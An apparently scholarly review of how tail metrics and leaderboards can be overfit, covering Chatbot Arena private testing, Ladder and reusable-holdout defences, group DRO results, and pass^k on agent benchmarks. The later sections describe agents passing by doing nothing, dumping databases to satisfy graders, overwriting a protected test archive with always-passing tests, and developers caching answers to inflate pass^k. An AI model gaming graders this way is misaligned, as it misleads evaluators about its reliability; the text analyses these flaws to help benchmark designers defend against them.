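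None of these results comes from a tail metric. The closest evidence is from Mussard and colleagues, who found that with 64 groups, tuning by worst-group accuracy often gave a lower worst-group score on new data than tuning by average accuracy. However, they tested one training method tuned on small validation groups, not a public leaderboard with competing teams.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

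Roelofs and colleagues could study every submission because Kaggle entrants can't remove their bad scores from the organisers' records. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where some developers could withdraw bad scores. Chatbot Arena's users enter a prompt and vote for the better of two answers from anonymous language models, and the leaderboard uses the votes to rate each model. Singh and colleagues analysed about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers.

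"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that the organisers of Chatbot Arena let a few developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions in a single month before releasing Llama 4. If the 27 had been equally good and their results independent, the best score would have been about two standard errors too high. That would be 0.8 percentage points for accuracy on 10,000 examples, but 8 points for accuracy on a hardest group of 100.

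This is an upper estimate of the luck if the versions were similar, because similar versions share some of it. The versions may also have differed in quality, so choosing the best one was partly ordinary product development. The objection to private testing is strongest where developers have unequal access, since a developer that tests 27 versions benefits more from luck than one that tests a single version, even if both choose honestly. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score permanently and limiting private versions, for example to three at a time. With three equally good versions, the best score is on average only 0.85 standard errors too high.

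They also report another advantage that repeated runs or new prompts would not remove. Developers receive users' prompts and votes from comparisons involving their own models, and Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%. A model trained this way learns the kinds of prompts that Arena users write and the answers they prefer, so it would do well on fresh prompts from the same users, but it might not be better for other users.

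Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which had submitted its own models to the leaderboard, and they disclose this. The conflict of interest doesn't affect the arithmetic of choosing the best of several versions.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm reduces what entrants can learn from a leaderboard. It publishes a new score only if a submission beats the team's previous best by more than a fixed step, and it rounds the published score to a multiple of that step. Otherwise it shows the old score again, so the team learns only that its submission didn't improve by more than the step.

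The proof counts the possible sequences of feedback. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the step is 0.05, a team can improve at most about 20 times. Its feedback consists only of the timing and sizes of these improvements, so there are far fewer possible sequences than if every submission received an exact score. Each possible sequence fixes the team's next submission in advance, so a standard bound for a fixed model applies. Adding up the error probabilities over all sequences gives a worst-case error on the order of (log(tn)/n)^(1/3) for t submissions, while exact scores allow an error on the order of √(t/n).

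The guarantee covers only the best submission so far, and it is very loose. With 100 submissions, 10,000 examples and the most favourable step, it limits the error to about 15 points at 95% confidence. For a hardest group of 100 examples, the limit is above 70 points, which is too high to be useful in practice.

In experiments, the Ladder did much better than its guarantee. Blum and Hardt ran the majority-vote attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 hidden answers. Kaggle's method of publishing nearly exact scores soon showed a large false improvement, but the Ladder showed only a small one. Under the Ladder, each success raises the score the next random submission must beat, so successes quickly become rare. The Ladder also did little harm to honest entrants, changing only a few neighbouring places in the top ten when Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition.

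That experiment used a version of the Ladder that calculates its step, the minimum improvement it requires, from the data. It compares the new submission with the previous best one on each example, and requires an improvement of more than s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences. If two classifiers disagree on 15% of examples, as the ImageNet models did, the step is about 0.4 percentage points on 10,000 examples and 3.9 on 100. A Ladder for a small worst group would therefore hide most ordinary progress.

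The counting argument doesn't require the score to be an average, but the comparison between submissions has to change:

- Pass^k is an average of one estimate per task, so the comparison works unchanged with tasks in place of examples.
- CVaR is the average of v + max(loss − v, 0)/α when v is the value-at-risk, so the organisers can compare these values example by example. Dividing by α makes the differences larger, so the step is usually larger too.
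- A minimum has no such form, because the worst group may differ between the two submissions. One cautious rule is to require the new submission to beat the published score in every group, by a margin based on that group's standard error.

The Ladder doesn't remove the luck in individual runs. An agent submitted repeatedly will sometimes clear the step by chance, so the organisers would need to rerun any agent that clears it and publish only the second result. The Ladder is also vulnerable to entrants with several accounts, since each account gets its own feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Testing private versions under different names would have the same effect.

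### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a different defence. A developer works freely with training data and uses hidden test data (the holdout) only to check the results. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a model's average on the training data with its average on the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the training average, and the developer learns only that they are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout average with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold, so the developer learns less about the holdout from which average it returns. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops returning results.

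Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on artificial data with 10,000 features that had no relation to the labels, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The simulated developer chose features that appeared to predict the label in both the training data and the holdout, then combined the strongest 500. Measured accuracy was above 63% on the ordinary holdout, while the Thresholdout estimate was valid to within its four-point threshold. The experiment used a lower threshold and less noise than the formal proof requires, so the result shows that the method can work in practice but doesn't carry the full guarantee.

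The noise added to a tail metric must be proportional to the metric's sensitivity. With 10,000 examples, a 5% CVaR needs 20 times as much noise as an average, and worst-group accuracy needs 100 times as much if the smallest group has 100 examples. If the noise would shift an average by 0.1 points, the corresponding noise would shift the worst-group score by 10 points.

The same paper describes SparseValidate, which avoids this problem by answering only yes/no questions, such as whether a model's worst-group accuracy exceeds 75%. The questions can concern any statistic, whatever its sensitivity. The guarantee depends on how many questions the developer asks and how many "yes" answers the algorithm may give. With 100 questions and at most two "yes" answers, there are 5,051 possible sequences of answers. If each question would have a one-in-a-million chance of a false "yes" on fresh data, the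 chance of a false "yes" on any one question is at most about 0.5%, even when the developer chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers.

A "yes" still establishes less when the group is smaller. A model with a true accuracy of 80% has about a one-in-a-million chance of scoring at least 1.9 points too high on 10,000 examples, or at least 17 points too high on 100. An organiser who wants that level of protection on a group of 100 could therefore confirm that a model is truly better than 80% only if its measured accuracy is at least 97%.

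## What happened when worst-group accuracy became a target

Researchers have competed on worst-group accuracy for longer than on the other three tail metrics. Since 2019, they have proposed many methods to raise it and compared them mostly on two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA.

### Two datasets with a misleading cue

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset to test whether a classifier trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds recognises the bird or only its surroundings. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of oceans, lakes or forests. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so a model can classify 95% of the training images correctly using only the background.

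CelebA is an older collection of celebrity photographs, and the task is to classify whether the person has blond hair. The misleading cue is sex, because 24% of the women in the training data are blond but only 2% of the men are. Each dataset has four groups, one for each combination of label and cue.

The table shows the rarest group in training. The group sizes come from *SAGE* (2026) for Waterbirds and from Jo, Kim and Chae's *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) for CelebA.

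| Dataset | Rarest group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbirds on land | 56 of 4,795 | 133 of 1,199 | 642 of 5,794 |
| CelebA | blond men | 1,387 of 162,770 | 182 of 19,867 | 180 of 19,962 |

At 90% accuracy, the standard error is 1.2 percentage points for the 642 waterbirds and 2.2 points for the 180 blond men. Misclassifying one more photograph of a blond man lowers that group's accuracy by more than half a point.

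The failure is far larger than this noise. In the main comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, an ordinary model averaged 94.9% accuracy on CelebA but only 47.8% on its worst group. On Waterbirds, the figures were 97.0% and 63.7%.

### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, where the loss is a number that rises as the model's answers get worse. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the loss of the worst group. If L_g is the average loss in group g, training looks for the model with the lowest value of

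max over groups g of L_g = max over weights q of (q₁L₁ + … + q_mL_m)

where the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The two sides are equal because the largest weighted sum puts all the weight on the worst group.

The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight for each group. At each step, it draws an example from one group, multiplies that group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescales all the weights to sum to 1. It then adjusts the model to reduce the loss on that example, with a step proportional to the group's new weight. Suppose four groups start with equal weights, and one has a loss of 2 while the others each have a loss of 0.2. If η = 0.1 and the losses stay constant, ten updates per group raise the high-loss group's weight from 25% to 67%.

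This objective is not enough on its own because a large network can fit every training example, including the 56 waterbirds on land. The training loss is then close to zero in every group, which leaves little to reduce in the worst one, although the model still fails on new images. With default settings, group DRO and ordinary training both scored 41.1% on CelebA's worst group. On Waterbirds' worst group, group DRO scored 76.9% and ordinary training 60.0%.

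The remedy is strong regularisation, which prevents a perfect fit. Sagawa and colleagues either raised the penalty on large network weights to 1,000 or 10,000 times its default or stopped training early. Under the strong penalty, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA, while ordinary training fell to 21.3% and 37.8%, because an ordinarily trained model that can't fit every example loses accuracy on the rare groups first. Accuracy also drops more between training and test data for small groups. To compensate, they added C/√n to the loss of each group with n examples, choosing C by tuning, which raised the Waterbirds score to 90.5%.

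The main comparison tuned the penalty and stopping point for each method and included a simpler method that draws training examples equally often from every group. In the third dataset, MultiNLI, the classifier must decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The misleading cue is a negation word such as "never".

| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
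|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. But on the two image datasets, equal sampling achieved almost 90% of group DRO's gain in worst-group accuracy.

### Simple balancing and a stronger baseline

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues examined such simple methods more thoroughly in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021). They balanced either the classes or the groups, by discarding examples from the larger ones (subsampling) or drawing more often from the smaller ones (reweighting). They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination five times. The table also includes Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains one model, finds the examples it gets wrong and gives them more weight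 when training a second.

| Method | Uses group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| JTT | no | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Class reweighting | no | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Group reweighting | yes | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
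| Group subsampling | yes | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | yes | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Group subsampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest, so on Waterbirds it trains on only 224 images, but it still had the highest score there. Group DRO has a higher average across all four datasets only because of MultiNLI. On the other three, subsampling is ahead by an average of 0.9 points. Subsampling took about five minutes per pass through the data, compared with 39 for group DRO.

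Balancing fails on MultiNLI. Only 7% of its training pairs contain a negation word, but subsampling the groups to remove this cue discards 96% of the data, and Idrissi and colleagues suggest that this loss outweighs the benefit. In theory, group DRO can also achieve a better worst case than any fixed weighting when the loss is non-convex, as it is for neural networks. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example of this, but prove that some fixed weighting does equally well when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped).

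The correction to the ordinary model's scores is more serious. On Waterbirds, group DRO led ordinary training by 27.7 points in the 2019 study but by only 1.6 points in the study by Idrissi and colleagues. On CelebA, its lead shrank from 41.1 points to 7.2. Both studies chose models by worst-group accuracy on validation data, but Idrissi and colleagues also searched over learning rates and batch sizes. Their best ordinary model for Waterbirds used batches of four images instead of 128.

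Later papers often kept the weaker baseline. Jo and colleagues list ordinary training at 62.6% on Waterbirds, and *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) lists it at 64.9%. A new method that scores 90% gains more than 25 points over either figure, but only 4.5 over the tuned model. The weaker baseline is reasonable for a developer who has no group labels, but not for one who uses them to tune the new method.

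### Twelve datasets

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, training more than 10,000 models. Its main results assume that neither the training nor the validation data has group labels, so methods that need group labels use class labels instead.

The highest average belonged to DFR, which keeps the features of an ordinary model and retrains only its final layer on balanced data. It averaged 66.2%, compared with 59.9% for ordinary training. The whole gain comes from four datasets:

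| Dataset | Ordinary training | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 41.7% | 75.8% |
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 89.0% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 73.7% |
| CXRMultisite (chest X-rays) | 50.1% | 60.8% |
| Average of the other eight | 62.5% | 62.0% |

Yang and colleagues explain this by the type of problem. Balancing the final layer added 8.1 points on datasets dominated by a misleading cue and 11.9 points on those where one class is rare. It made no difference where some attributes are rare but unrelated to the label, and it lowered accuracy by 0.4 points where the test data contain attributes absent from training. In the first two cases, an ordinary model already has useful features but combines them badly. In the last case, the training data contain no examples of the missing group to balance.

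They also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tend to have lower worst-case precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, taken at its worst across classes. Each group combines an attribute with a true label, so worst-group accuracy measures how many members of each class the model finds, but not how many false alarms it raises for that class.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 X-rays show a disease. Model A finds 30 of them and raises 20 false alarms, while model B finds 45 and raises 95. Model A has 60% accuracy on its worse class and model B has 90%, but 60% of A's alarms are correct and only 32% of B's. Yang and colleagues call this trade-off fundamental, though their evidence is a correlation across models on selected datasets. A model that separates sick from healthy patients better could improve both numbers. But a developer can raise worst-group accuracy just by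 predicting the rare class more often, and a ranking by that metric alone would not show the extra false alarms.

### Dependence on labelled validation data

Idrissi and colleagues used worst-group validation accuracy to choose each method's settings and decide when to stop training, so even the methods that train without group labels needed them in the validation set. When they chose by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group test accuracy fell by 10.4 to 24.4 points, depending on the method. Using group labels in training made less difference, as the best method that used them was only 4.3 points ahead of the best method that didn't.

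Tuning for worst-group accuracy is easier on Waterbirds than it would be in practice. Sagawa and colleagues put half of the waterbirds in the validation set on land, compared with only 5% in the training set. They warn that tuning on a validation set as skewed as the training data would be harder and noisier. Such a set would contain about 13 waterbirds on land instead of 133. If accuracy on that group were 90%, the standard error of the estimate would be about eight percentage points instead of 2.6.

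Yang and colleagues found that stopping training when accuracy on the worst class is highest is a simple substitute for using group labels. Across six datasets, this lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 1.8 points compared with the best possible stopping point, while stopping at the highest average accuracy lowered it by 15.0. The substitute did worst on CelebA, where it lost 5.0 points. Blond men are 6% of the blond people in CelebA's validation set, so accuracy on the blond class mainly reflects accuracy on women.

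Recent papers are more careful about these differences. *ProME* (2026) sorts competing methods by their access to group labels, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) marks whether each method uses labels from the training data, the validation data or both. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) uses worst-group accuracy to choose a stopping point only for methods that have group labels, and evaluates the rest after their last pass through the data. Without such distinctions, a method can rank higher just because it uses more labels.

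### Changing who is in the worst group

Jo and colleagues tested whether scores stay high when the make-up of the rarest group changes. In CelebA, the blond men had no glasses in the training images but wore them in the test images. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were waterfowl such as mallards in training and seabirds such as gulls in the test. In the third dataset, handwritten digits with colour as the misleading cue, they rotated the rarest group's test images by 90 degrees. A quarter of the digit labels are deliberately wrong, so even a perfect classifier would score about 75%.

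They compared DFR and group DRO with three other methods. LISA blends pairs of training images, and PDE starts with a small balanced set and gradually adds the rest of the data. Their own method extends group DRO. It also protects against small changes in the network's internal description of each image, and allows larger changes for smaller groups. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy on the original and the shifted data.

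| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDE | 91.0% → 56.3% | 90.3% → 84.4% | 72.6% → 65.3% |
| Group DRO | 89.3% → 59.8% | 90.6% → 91.7% | 73.1% → 65.9% |
| LISA | 89.3% → 60.6% | 89.2% → 79.1% | 73.3% → 42.9% |
| DFR | 80.7% → 50.3% | 90.2% → 89.2% | 59.8% → 28.0% |
| Jo and colleagues' method | 90.4% → 72.1% | 90.8% → 93.7% | 73.6% → 71.8% |

PDE ranks first on the original CelebA, but on the shifted version it loses 34.7 points and falls to fourth. The other established methods lose 29 to 30 points, and Jo and colleagues' own method loses 18.

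The experiment has several weaknesses. Jo and colleagues designed both the test and one of the competing methods, which targets exactly this kind of change, although they tuned it without the shifted test data. Few blond men in CelebA wear glasses, so the shifted scores depend on few photographs. PDE's score varied widely over its three seeds (± 11.2 points). PDE's original score comes from its own paper, while Jo and colleagues ran the shifted test themselves, so a difference in implementation could explain part of the drop.

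The experiment shows that a score of 91% on CelebA's blond men is a poor guide to accuracy on other blond men, but the drop doesn't prove that competition caused overfitting to the benchmark. Any model might struggle with glasses if no blond man in its training data wore them, and the shifted comparison doesn't include a model trained in the ordinary way. A direct test of overfitting would need new photographs of the same four groups, like the new test sets that Recht and colleagues built for ImageNet.

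Wrong labels make two of the methods appear to improve on Waterbirds when the group changes. The original dataset counts three landbird species, including the western meadowlark, as waterbirds, and Jo and colleagues corrected this only in the shifted version. When they re-scored group DRO and their own method on the original data with corrected labels, both did worse after the shift. Group DRO fell from 94.1% to 91.7%, and their own method fell from 95.1% to 93.7%. They did not re-score the other methods, so the losses of those methods on Waterbirds are probably larger than the table shows.

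The wrong labels also limit what the original benchmark can measure. The source collection has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, or about 59 per species, so the three mislabeled species make up about 7% of the 2,663 photographs labeled as waterbirds. A model that identified every bird correctly would score only about 93% on waterbirds under the original labels. To do better, it would have to learn the mistakes from the training data.

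### How much of the progress was real

*Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) lists a 2024 method called CPT at 93.5% on Waterbirds and 92.0% on CelebA. These scores are 2.1 and 3.1 points higher than group DRO's from 2019. If the rarest groups still have the lowest accuracy, the gains amount to about 13 more birds and six more photographs of blond men classified correctly. The Waterbirds score is also at about the level where the wrong labels begin to matter.

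The scores of a single method vary more than this between papers. The same 2026 table gives group DRO 86.5% on Waterbirds, and the other papers report the following:

| Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | 63.7% | 91.4% |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | 87.1% |
| Yang and colleagues, without group labels | 69.1% | 73.1% |
| Jo and colleagues, original labels | 62.6% | 90.6% |
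| Jo and colleagues, corrected labels | not tested | 94.1% |

Correcting the labels raised group DRO's score by 3.5 points, more than the gain from 2019 to CPT. The small differences between recent methods on Waterbirds are therefore weak evidence that one is better than another.

The early progress is much more convincing. Average accuracy had hidden the fact that a model misclassified more than half of blond men, and pursuing worst-group accuracy led to remedies that needed little more computation than ordinary training. Some of these remedies also work on other data. DFR, for example, added 34 points on CheXpert. The remedies also don't depend on a perfect choice of groups. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced sex in CelebA with lipstick and four mostly irrelevant attributes, making 64 groups, group DRO still scored 78.9% on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% when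 it used the original groups and 37.8% for ordinary training.

Targeting worst-group accuracy therefore led to real progress on misleading cues and rare classes, most of it within the first few years. Claims that one specialised method is generally better have held up less well. Mussard and colleagues repeated Idrissi and colleagues' comparison with up to 144 groups and found that the ranking of methods changed with the number of groups, while simple balancing remained competitive.

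Better pretraining may matter more than the choice of method. Yang and colleagues found consistent and significant gains in worst-group accuracy when they used image models pretrained on larger and more varied datasets. *ProME* and *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) still use ResNet-50 for Waterbirds and CelebA, as Sagawa and colleagues did in 2019. The two papers' results are therefore weak evidence about whether specialised methods would still help a stronger pretrained model.

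## How pass^k can rise without a more reliable agent

An agent becomes more reliable at a task when its chance of completing the task correctly goes up. Pass^k measures how often k runs in a row receive a passing grade. It can also rise when grades are wrong, when runs are copies of one another, when organisers switch to an easier simulated customer, or when training improves performance on easy tasks at the expense of hard ones.

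### An agent that does nothing

In some τ-bench tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, which leaves the database unchanged, and the grader checks for an unchanged database. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent that returns only empty responses also passes these tasks, which make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. In the original study by Yao and colleagues, gpt-4o averaged 35.2% on the airline tasks, lower than an agent that does nothing.

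The do-nothing agent behaves identically in every run, so its pass^k on the airline tasks is 38% for every k. gpt-4o's pass^k falls as k grows. An agent with the same success probability on every task would need that probability to be 88.6% to match the do-nothing agent on pass^8, and 95.3% to match it on pass^20.

Repeated runs filter out random grading errors. If a grader wrongly passed one failed run in ten at random, a task that the agent never completes would have a pass^1 of 10% but a pass^8 of one in a hundred million. But a grading flaw that wrongly passes every run gives the task full credit at every k.

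Zhu and colleagues found other flaws of this kind. An agent can pass one airline task and about 4% of the retail tasks by sending the customer the entire database, because the grader passes any reply that contains certain text from it. SWE-Lancer, a software benchmark, keeps its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent can overwrite the archive's contents without the password. It could score 100% without completing any task by substituting a test that always passes. Seven of the ten benchmarks they examined had graders that could misjudge the outcome.

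The simplest check is to run trivial agents, such as one that does nothing and one that returns the whole database, and publish their scores beside the real entries. A suspiciously perfect record is another warning sign. In CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents consistently passed the check for one type of attack. The attack was supposed to make a web application contact a server, but the agents had a shortcut to that server. Closing the shortcut lowered success rates by ten points.

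A grader can also require evidence that the agent did the work. If a customer asks for a ticket change that the rules forbid, the grader could check that the agent looked up the booking and told the customer why the change wasn't allowed. Li and colleagues had reviewers confirm that the grader for each Thinkingbox task rejects an agent that does nothing.

### The corrected airline tasks

The *Benchmark* page of Princeton HAL's reliability tracker covers the 26 airline tasks left after 24 faulty ones were removed. Some of the removed tasks had answer keys that broke the airline's policy, for instance by including cancellations that the policy forbids. Others required actions on dates that had already passed.

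The 13 agents on that page have accuracies from 32.1% to 83.1%, averaging 62%. Princeton HAL's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, original)* page, which covers the original 50 tasks, also lists 13 agents, with accuracies from 21.3% to 58.8%, averaging 44%. If both pages report the same agents and runs, the agents passed only about 25% of their attempts at the excluded tasks.

A developer who compares an old score on 50 tasks with a new one on 26 could therefore see a large gain from an unchanged agent. An agent that fails all 24 excluded tasks and has a pass^k of 30% on the original set would score 58% on the corrected set. Scores from the two sets should be ranked separately.

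The correction may not solve the do-nothing problem, because the page doesn't list "can be passed by doing nothing" among its reasons for excluding tasks. The do-nothing agent passes 19 of the original 50 tasks. It could score anywhere from 0% to 73% on the corrected set, depending on how many of those 19 remain.

Removing tasks also makes rankings less precise. For an agent with a pass^k near 50% and k runs per task, cutting the benchmark from 50 tasks to 26 raises the standard error for the wider population of tasks from about seven points to ten. Repairing the faulty tasks takes more work than deleting them but avoids this loss.

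### Repeating the same answer

Agent A from the opening example succeeds on 80% of its runs at every task. Suppose its developer makes it store the result of its first run at each task and repeat that result on all later runs. This turns it into agent B, which passes the same 80% of tasks every time. The table compares this change with making it for only half the tasks, and with a real improvement.

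| Change to agent A | pass^1 | pass^8 | pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 80% | 17% | 99% |
| Repeats its first result on half the tasks | 80% | 48% | 90% |
| Repeats its first result on every task | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Succeeds on 90% of runs at every task | 90% | 43% | 99.9% |

The agent that really improved makes half as many mistakes as before, yet both agents with stored results beat it on pass^8.

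The same trick could change a real ranking. Kimi-K3 averages 57.4% on Thinkingbox-Bench, with an unbiased pass^20 of 13.4%. If it repeated its first result on every later attempt at the same task, its pass^20 would be about 57%, ahead of Claude Opus 5's 47.5%. If every developer did this, each agent's pass^20 would equal its average, and the ranking would give no information beyond pass^1.

Deterministic decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next word, also makes runs more alike, without the developer having to store answers. It can raise or lower the average success rate too, because the most likely answer to a task may be right or wrong. Some variation usually remains, partly because a simulated customer may word its replies differently each time.

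On Thinkingbox, however, the customer's first message is identical in every run. Li and colleagues audited 15,000 conversations and found that the simulated customer wrote no further messages in 5,843 of them. In these conversations, only the agent and its software can cause runs to differ.

The sign of this is a rise in pass^k without a rise in pass^1, usually with a fall in pass@k. If the average success rate stays the same while the agent becomes more likely to succeed on some tasks, it must have become less likely to succeed on others. Publishing all three scores lets readers see this. Consistency alone can mislead. In Princeton HAL's results on the 26 tasks, the least accurate of the 13 agents, at 32.1%, had the second-highest outcome consistency, behind only the most accurate agent.

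Stored results would still benefit some users, such as a company that runs the same payroll job every month and can test it once. But a customer who contacts an airline only once has the same 80% chance of success as before.

Even the company gains only if its jobs are identical. Suppose an agent always gives the same response to the same text, but succeeds on only 80% of the ways a request can be worded. Repeating one wording gives a pass^8 of 80%. But if eight customers make the same request in their own words, the chance that the agent succeeds for all eight is 17%.

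Benchmark organisers can measure what those customers would experience by rewording the request for each run and changing details that don't affect the correct answer. Princeton HAL already tests agents with reworded prompts, but it scores how well they keep their average accuracy. An agent could keep its average while passing different tasks after the rewording, so organisers would have to compute pass^k across the wordings.

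### Customers played by a language model

A simulated customer's mistakes lower pass^k much more than they lower pass^1, the average success rate. Suppose an agent handles every task perfectly, but the customer ruins 2% of runs at random, for example by inventing an order number. Pass^1 is then 98%, but pass^20 is 67%. If the organisers replaced the customer with one that makes no mistakes, pass^20 would rise by 33 points with no change to the agent.

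In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of model playing the customer matters. They kept gpt-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the customer model, with three runs for each.

| Model playing the customer | Agent's average success | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% | 3.3 |
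| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 1.2 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% | 3.5 |

Noise alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the two Claude models about 3% of the time. Since this gap is the largest among six possible comparisons, the evidence that the customer model matters is only moderate. A newer customer model may also have seen the benchmark's tasks in training.

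Seshadri and colleagues then replaced the simulated customer with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They used 18 retail tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. They based the levels on five earlier runs in which GPT-4o played both agent and customer. The levels ranged from tasks that failed in every run to tasks that succeeded in every run. Each participant attempted four tasks.

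The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants, compared with 50% with simulated customers. The simulated rate is 50% because the tasks were grouped by their success rate with simulated customers, at levels spaced evenly from 0% to 100%. The gaps at individual levels were larger on average, at 15.1 points in absolute value. On the tasks that had always failed with a simulated customer, the agent succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans. On the tasks that had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with only 39.0%.

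Part of the improvement on the hardest tasks is probably a selection effect. A task that failed five times out of five may still have a moderate chance of success, so new runs could succeed even with the same simulated customer. Selection doesn't explain the drop from 60% to 39%, because GPT-4o's average over all retail tasks was higher than 60%. But each level had only three tasks, so the pattern may not hold for other tasks.

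The agent also succeeded less often with American participants who spoke African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with those who spoke Standard American English (50.6%). Among participants aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 percentage points, though only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. A benchmark with one type of simulated customer can't reveal such differences, no matter how many times it repeats each task.

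In a larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in every τ-bench task in both domains, with three people per task. The same agent also served customers played by 31 language models. They combined six comparisons into an index from 0 to 100: four of how the customer behaves, one of the agent's success rates, and one of customers' ratings of the agent. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

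The simulated customers were more cooperative than real people and varied less. They gave all their information at the start, rarely seemed unsure, and tended to work around the agent's mistakes instead of complaining. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers create an "easy mode" that makes agents look more successful than they are with real people.

Much of the gap in the index comes from style and ratings, which aren't part of pass^k. The gap in task success was much smaller. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and compared success rates at each level. Success rates with GPT-4o's simulated customers differed from those with people by 9.6 points on average, while groups of people differed from one another by 8.1. Some simulators were far worse, such as HumanLike-7B, a specialised model, which differed by 22 points.

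For pass^k, the similarity between simulated customers may matter more than their average difficulty. Suppose an agent succeeds with 95% of customers who explain themselves clearly and 65% of those who don't, and the two groups are the same size. If every simulated customer is clear, pass^1 is 95% instead of 80%, but pass^8 is 66% instead of 17%, the chance of succeeding with eight randomly chosen customers.

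A ranking needs the same customer model, version and instructions for every agent. If the organisers change any of these, they have to rerun the older agents, or newer ones may gain or lose from the change. Scoring each agent with two or three customer models would show whether its rank depends on one of them. Organisers who discard runs because of customer mistakes must also check the successful runs for such mistakes, because discarding only failed runs raises the agent's pass^k.

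### Training on tasks from the same sandbox

A developer can also raise pass^k by training on tasks like those in the benchmark. Li and colleagues did this with Qwen3.8-27B, using reinforcement learning on 187 Thinkingbox tasks. The model attempted each task eight times, and the training method, GRPO, made the actions in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. GRPO provides no training signal when all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, so Li and colleagues replaced those groups of attempts. They also left out tasks that the model almost always or almost never completed before this training.

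Milletarì and Kundu made their before-and-after comparison on the benchmark's other four domains as well as on booking tasks. The last three columns count the tasks whose measured success rate rose, fell or stayed the same.

| Domain | Average before | Average after | Rose | Fell | Same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel bookings | 53.4% | 62.7% | 62 | 24 | 18 |
| Car insurance | 47.9% | 56.5% | 58 | 28 | 14 |
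| Consulting support | 45.7% | 54.5% | 57 | 30 | 14 |
| Retail | 64.0% | 67.9% | 45 | 16 | 37 |
| Banking support | 47.9% | 62.4% | 69 | 28 | 7 |

The averages rose in all five domains. The estimates of pass^5 and pass^20 also rose, but pass@20 barely changed. The untrained model already completed 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 runs, so pass@20 had little room to rise. Training mainly turned occasional successes into frequent ones, as expected of GRPO when it learns only from tasks with mixed results. The gain in reliability on these tasks is real, since pass^1 rose along with pass^k.

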